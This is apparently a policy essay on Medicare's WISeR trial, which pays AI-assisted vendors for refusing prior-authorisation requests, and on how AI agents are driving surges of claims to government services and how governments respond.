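Medicare is trying a much riskier arrangement. Since January 2026, a trial called WISeR has used private companies with AI tools to review requests for prior authorisation, or advance approval of treatment, for 13 services in six states. It is due to run until the end of 2031. The reviews determine whether Medicare will pay for a treatment and don't affect enrolment, but the trial shows what can happen when a vendor's income depends on denying requests.

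According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), each qualifying refusal can earn the vendor 25% of what Medicare would typically have spent, adjusted for the vendor's quality score and for savings Medicare was already making. Before those adjustments, the vendor earns $250 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records of the trial, found that a low quality score reduces the payment by only 5% to 10%, or at most $25 on a $250 payment.

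The vendor may refuse a request that has technical errors or doesn't contain enough to show that the treatment meets Medicare's rules, so a missing document can be enough for a refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times. The vendor loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds, but keeps it if the doctor gives up.

Suppose a vendor refuses 100 requests for $1,000 procedures because each lacks a page of notes. Seventy doctors send the page and get approval, while thirty never reply. The vendor earns up to

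$$30 \times \$250 = \$7{,}500$$

although nobody has found that any of the thirty patients didn't need the treatment. The vendor would lose money by ringing those thirty offices to ask for the page.

Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer with back pain, shows how easily a patient can drop out. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that he had to make two trips, totalling 10 hours on the road, to get one spinal injection. His clinic then wanted him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, but he hasn't gone.

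Doctors can also treat first and bill afterwards. The vendor then asks for medical records, and if none arrive within 45 days, Medicare's claims contractor denies the claim. In Ohio, this can happen even when a doctor sends the records on time. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2026), guidance from CGS, the state's claims contractor, warns doctors not to use a certain letter as a cover sheet, because the vendor can't match it to a claim. If they do, the claim may be denied for "non-receipt of records", and the doctor has to appeal.

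### What the first year of WISeR showed

Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told Virtix in March that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters and that its pattern of denials raised questions. Vendors are supposed to explain each refusal in detail, and a doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell which missing document to send.

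CMS sent warnings or demands to four of the six vendors in those months. New Jersey's vendor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Arizona's had sent no decision letters, and blamed technical problems and a late start. Sen. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two. Cantwell opposes the trial and the hospitals have an interest in its failure, but the delays are consistent with CMS's own letters to the vendors.

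These records don't prove that the payments caused the refusals. Medicare already had a smaller prior authorisation scheme, whose contractors are paid the cost of their reviews and gain nothing by refusing. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* reports that they approved just under 75% of 207,000 requests in fiscal year 2023, and that an audit found 99% of their decisions accurate. So refusal rates can be high even when reviewers aren't rewarded for refusing. About a quarter of the refusals that doctors challenged were overturned at the first appeal, almost always because the doctor had sent more documents.

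Missing paperwork probably explains many of WISeR's refusals too. An executive at Cohere Health expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to send, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In June, Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the number of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state, along with the main reasons for dismissal. The reasons for refusal would be even more useful, and CMS would need to count them to show how many requests were refused because of missing paperwork rather than because the treatment was unnecessary.

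The trial is meant to reduce wasteful care, which makes up 25% of US health spending according to an estimate CMS cites. The agency chose services that it considers prone to fraud or misuse. In the Federal Register (2025), it pointed to an earlier prior authorisation scheme for routine ambulance trips, which did not lead to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Vendors must also exempt doctors who submit at least 10 requests and have at least 90% approved, which spares reliable doctors the paperwork. But the vendor decides what to approve and earns nothing from exempt doctors, so the exemption also gives it a reason to refuse requests.

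One vendor, Innovaccer, planned a much more lenient default. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software for Ohio wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. Any vendor could likewise approve requests its software can't process, if the contract didn't make that expensive.

Congress may end the trial before there is better evidence. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for the trial, and the temporary law now funding it expires on 11 December. If a state used the same payment model for Medicaid renewals, the incentive would probably do more harm, because people renewing their coverage have no billing office to resubmit a form for them.

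### Agents on both sides

An agent working for an applicant can help them deal with a strict agency by finding a missing page and writing an appeal. But if many applicants use such agents, the agency may respond in ways that make claiming harder for everyone.

Prior authorisation is an early example. Doctors' offices use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a January workshop where several participants reported "bot wars", automated exchanges that increase the number of messages about each request. Each round costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's office $20 to $30. The institute found that AI may make requests cheaper for individual organisations but has not reduced the system's overall cost.

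The more promising approach is to tell the applicant's software what is missing before it submits anything. In a pilot by the drug-benefit company Optum Rx and Cleveland Clinic, refusals over missing information fell by 68%. The pilot was narrow and the result is self-reported, but a benefits agency could do something similar by publishing its document rules in a form that software can read.

Benefits offices have less room to absorb extra work. An office that receives 1,000 claims a week and spends 20 minutes on each needs about 333 staff hours. If agents bring in 30% more claims and each claim takes 30 minutes to read, it needs 650 hours, about 317 more. A surge can be a sign of success, because some of the extra claims will come from eligible people who could not get through the old form, but the office still has to find the extra hours.

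Higher take-up can also strain the benefit budget. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up. If a government expects 70,000 of 100,000 eligible people to claim $3,000 each, it will budget $210 million. If agents help another 15,000 to claim, it will need $45 million more, and ministers may look for ways to narrow eligibility.

### Evidence of a surge

The broadest search for such surges is by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define flooding as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots. They found 84 possible cases in 11 countries, using this process:

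1. A language model searched the web for candidate services in 12 countries and 13 areas, such as benefits, tax and the courts. It named 2,288.
2. A researcher removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 2,210.
3. Language models gathered evidence on each service and recommended whether to keep it.
4. The researcher checked every recommendation and made the final choice.

To count, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source that linked the change to AI. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

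In 87% of the cases, the main cause was legally sophisticated text that is easy to produce. Agents that navigate websites on their own, like those in Propel's trial, did not yet appear to be causing surges. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants now win more often. In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits.

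Schmitz and colleagues say their study can't show that AI caused these surges or how common they are. They looked only for services with a surge that somebody had blamed on AI. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Changes in policy or the economy can also raise demand.

They argue that any other explanation would require many separate sources to have made the same mistake. But the sources could share a mistake, because officials in different countries read similar news and a backlog is less embarrassing if chatbots caused it. The study could also have missed many cases. Only nine of the 84 it found concern benefits and social protection, perhaps because officials easily notice a long AI-written letter but can't tell whether an agent or a person ticked a box.

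### From a surge to fees and appointments

Governments act on what they believe is happening, even without proof. They responded to AI in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, in 14 they made requests harder to submit, and in 13 they made small changes to the service. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their IP addresses.

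Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to stop most floods. They also expect governments to use these barriers often, because an office can close an online form or require an appointment much faster than it can rebuild a service. Many places ban fees for welfare applications, so a benefits office is more likely to use in-person checks, identity checks or a limit on the number of claims.

These measures do the most harm to poorer people and those who struggle with technology. A woman who fills in her own form and lives 40 miles from the office had nothing to do with the surge, but she now has to find a lift and take a day off work to get there. A man with a capable agent may barely notice a new online check, since software can now pass many of the puzzles websites use to identify humans. A limit on claims could also penalise someone who submits a second form to correct a mistake in the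 first.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments take three steps before a surge. They should check which services are most exposed, starting with those that pay well and have relied on complicated forms to keep demand down. They should add digital identity to the most exposed services, which would let them limit repeat claims and fill in known details automatically. And they should find out which responses are legal, so that staff don't have to guess during a crisis.

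Digital identity is the most uncertain of the three. The same paper lists identity checks among the barriers that governments have used to suppress demand, and a homeless man whose identity documents were stolen may be unable to pass one. An agency that adopts digital identity therefore needs an alternative for people who can't use it, and enough staff to keep that alternative running.

Larger changes could remove the need for many claims. An agency could use structured questions instead of open text boxes, and pay some benefits without an application. These projects can take years and may need new laws, so they can't help once a surge has begun. A Medicaid agency could start with ex parte renewals, which already have a legal basis and require no form for either side's agent to fill in or read.
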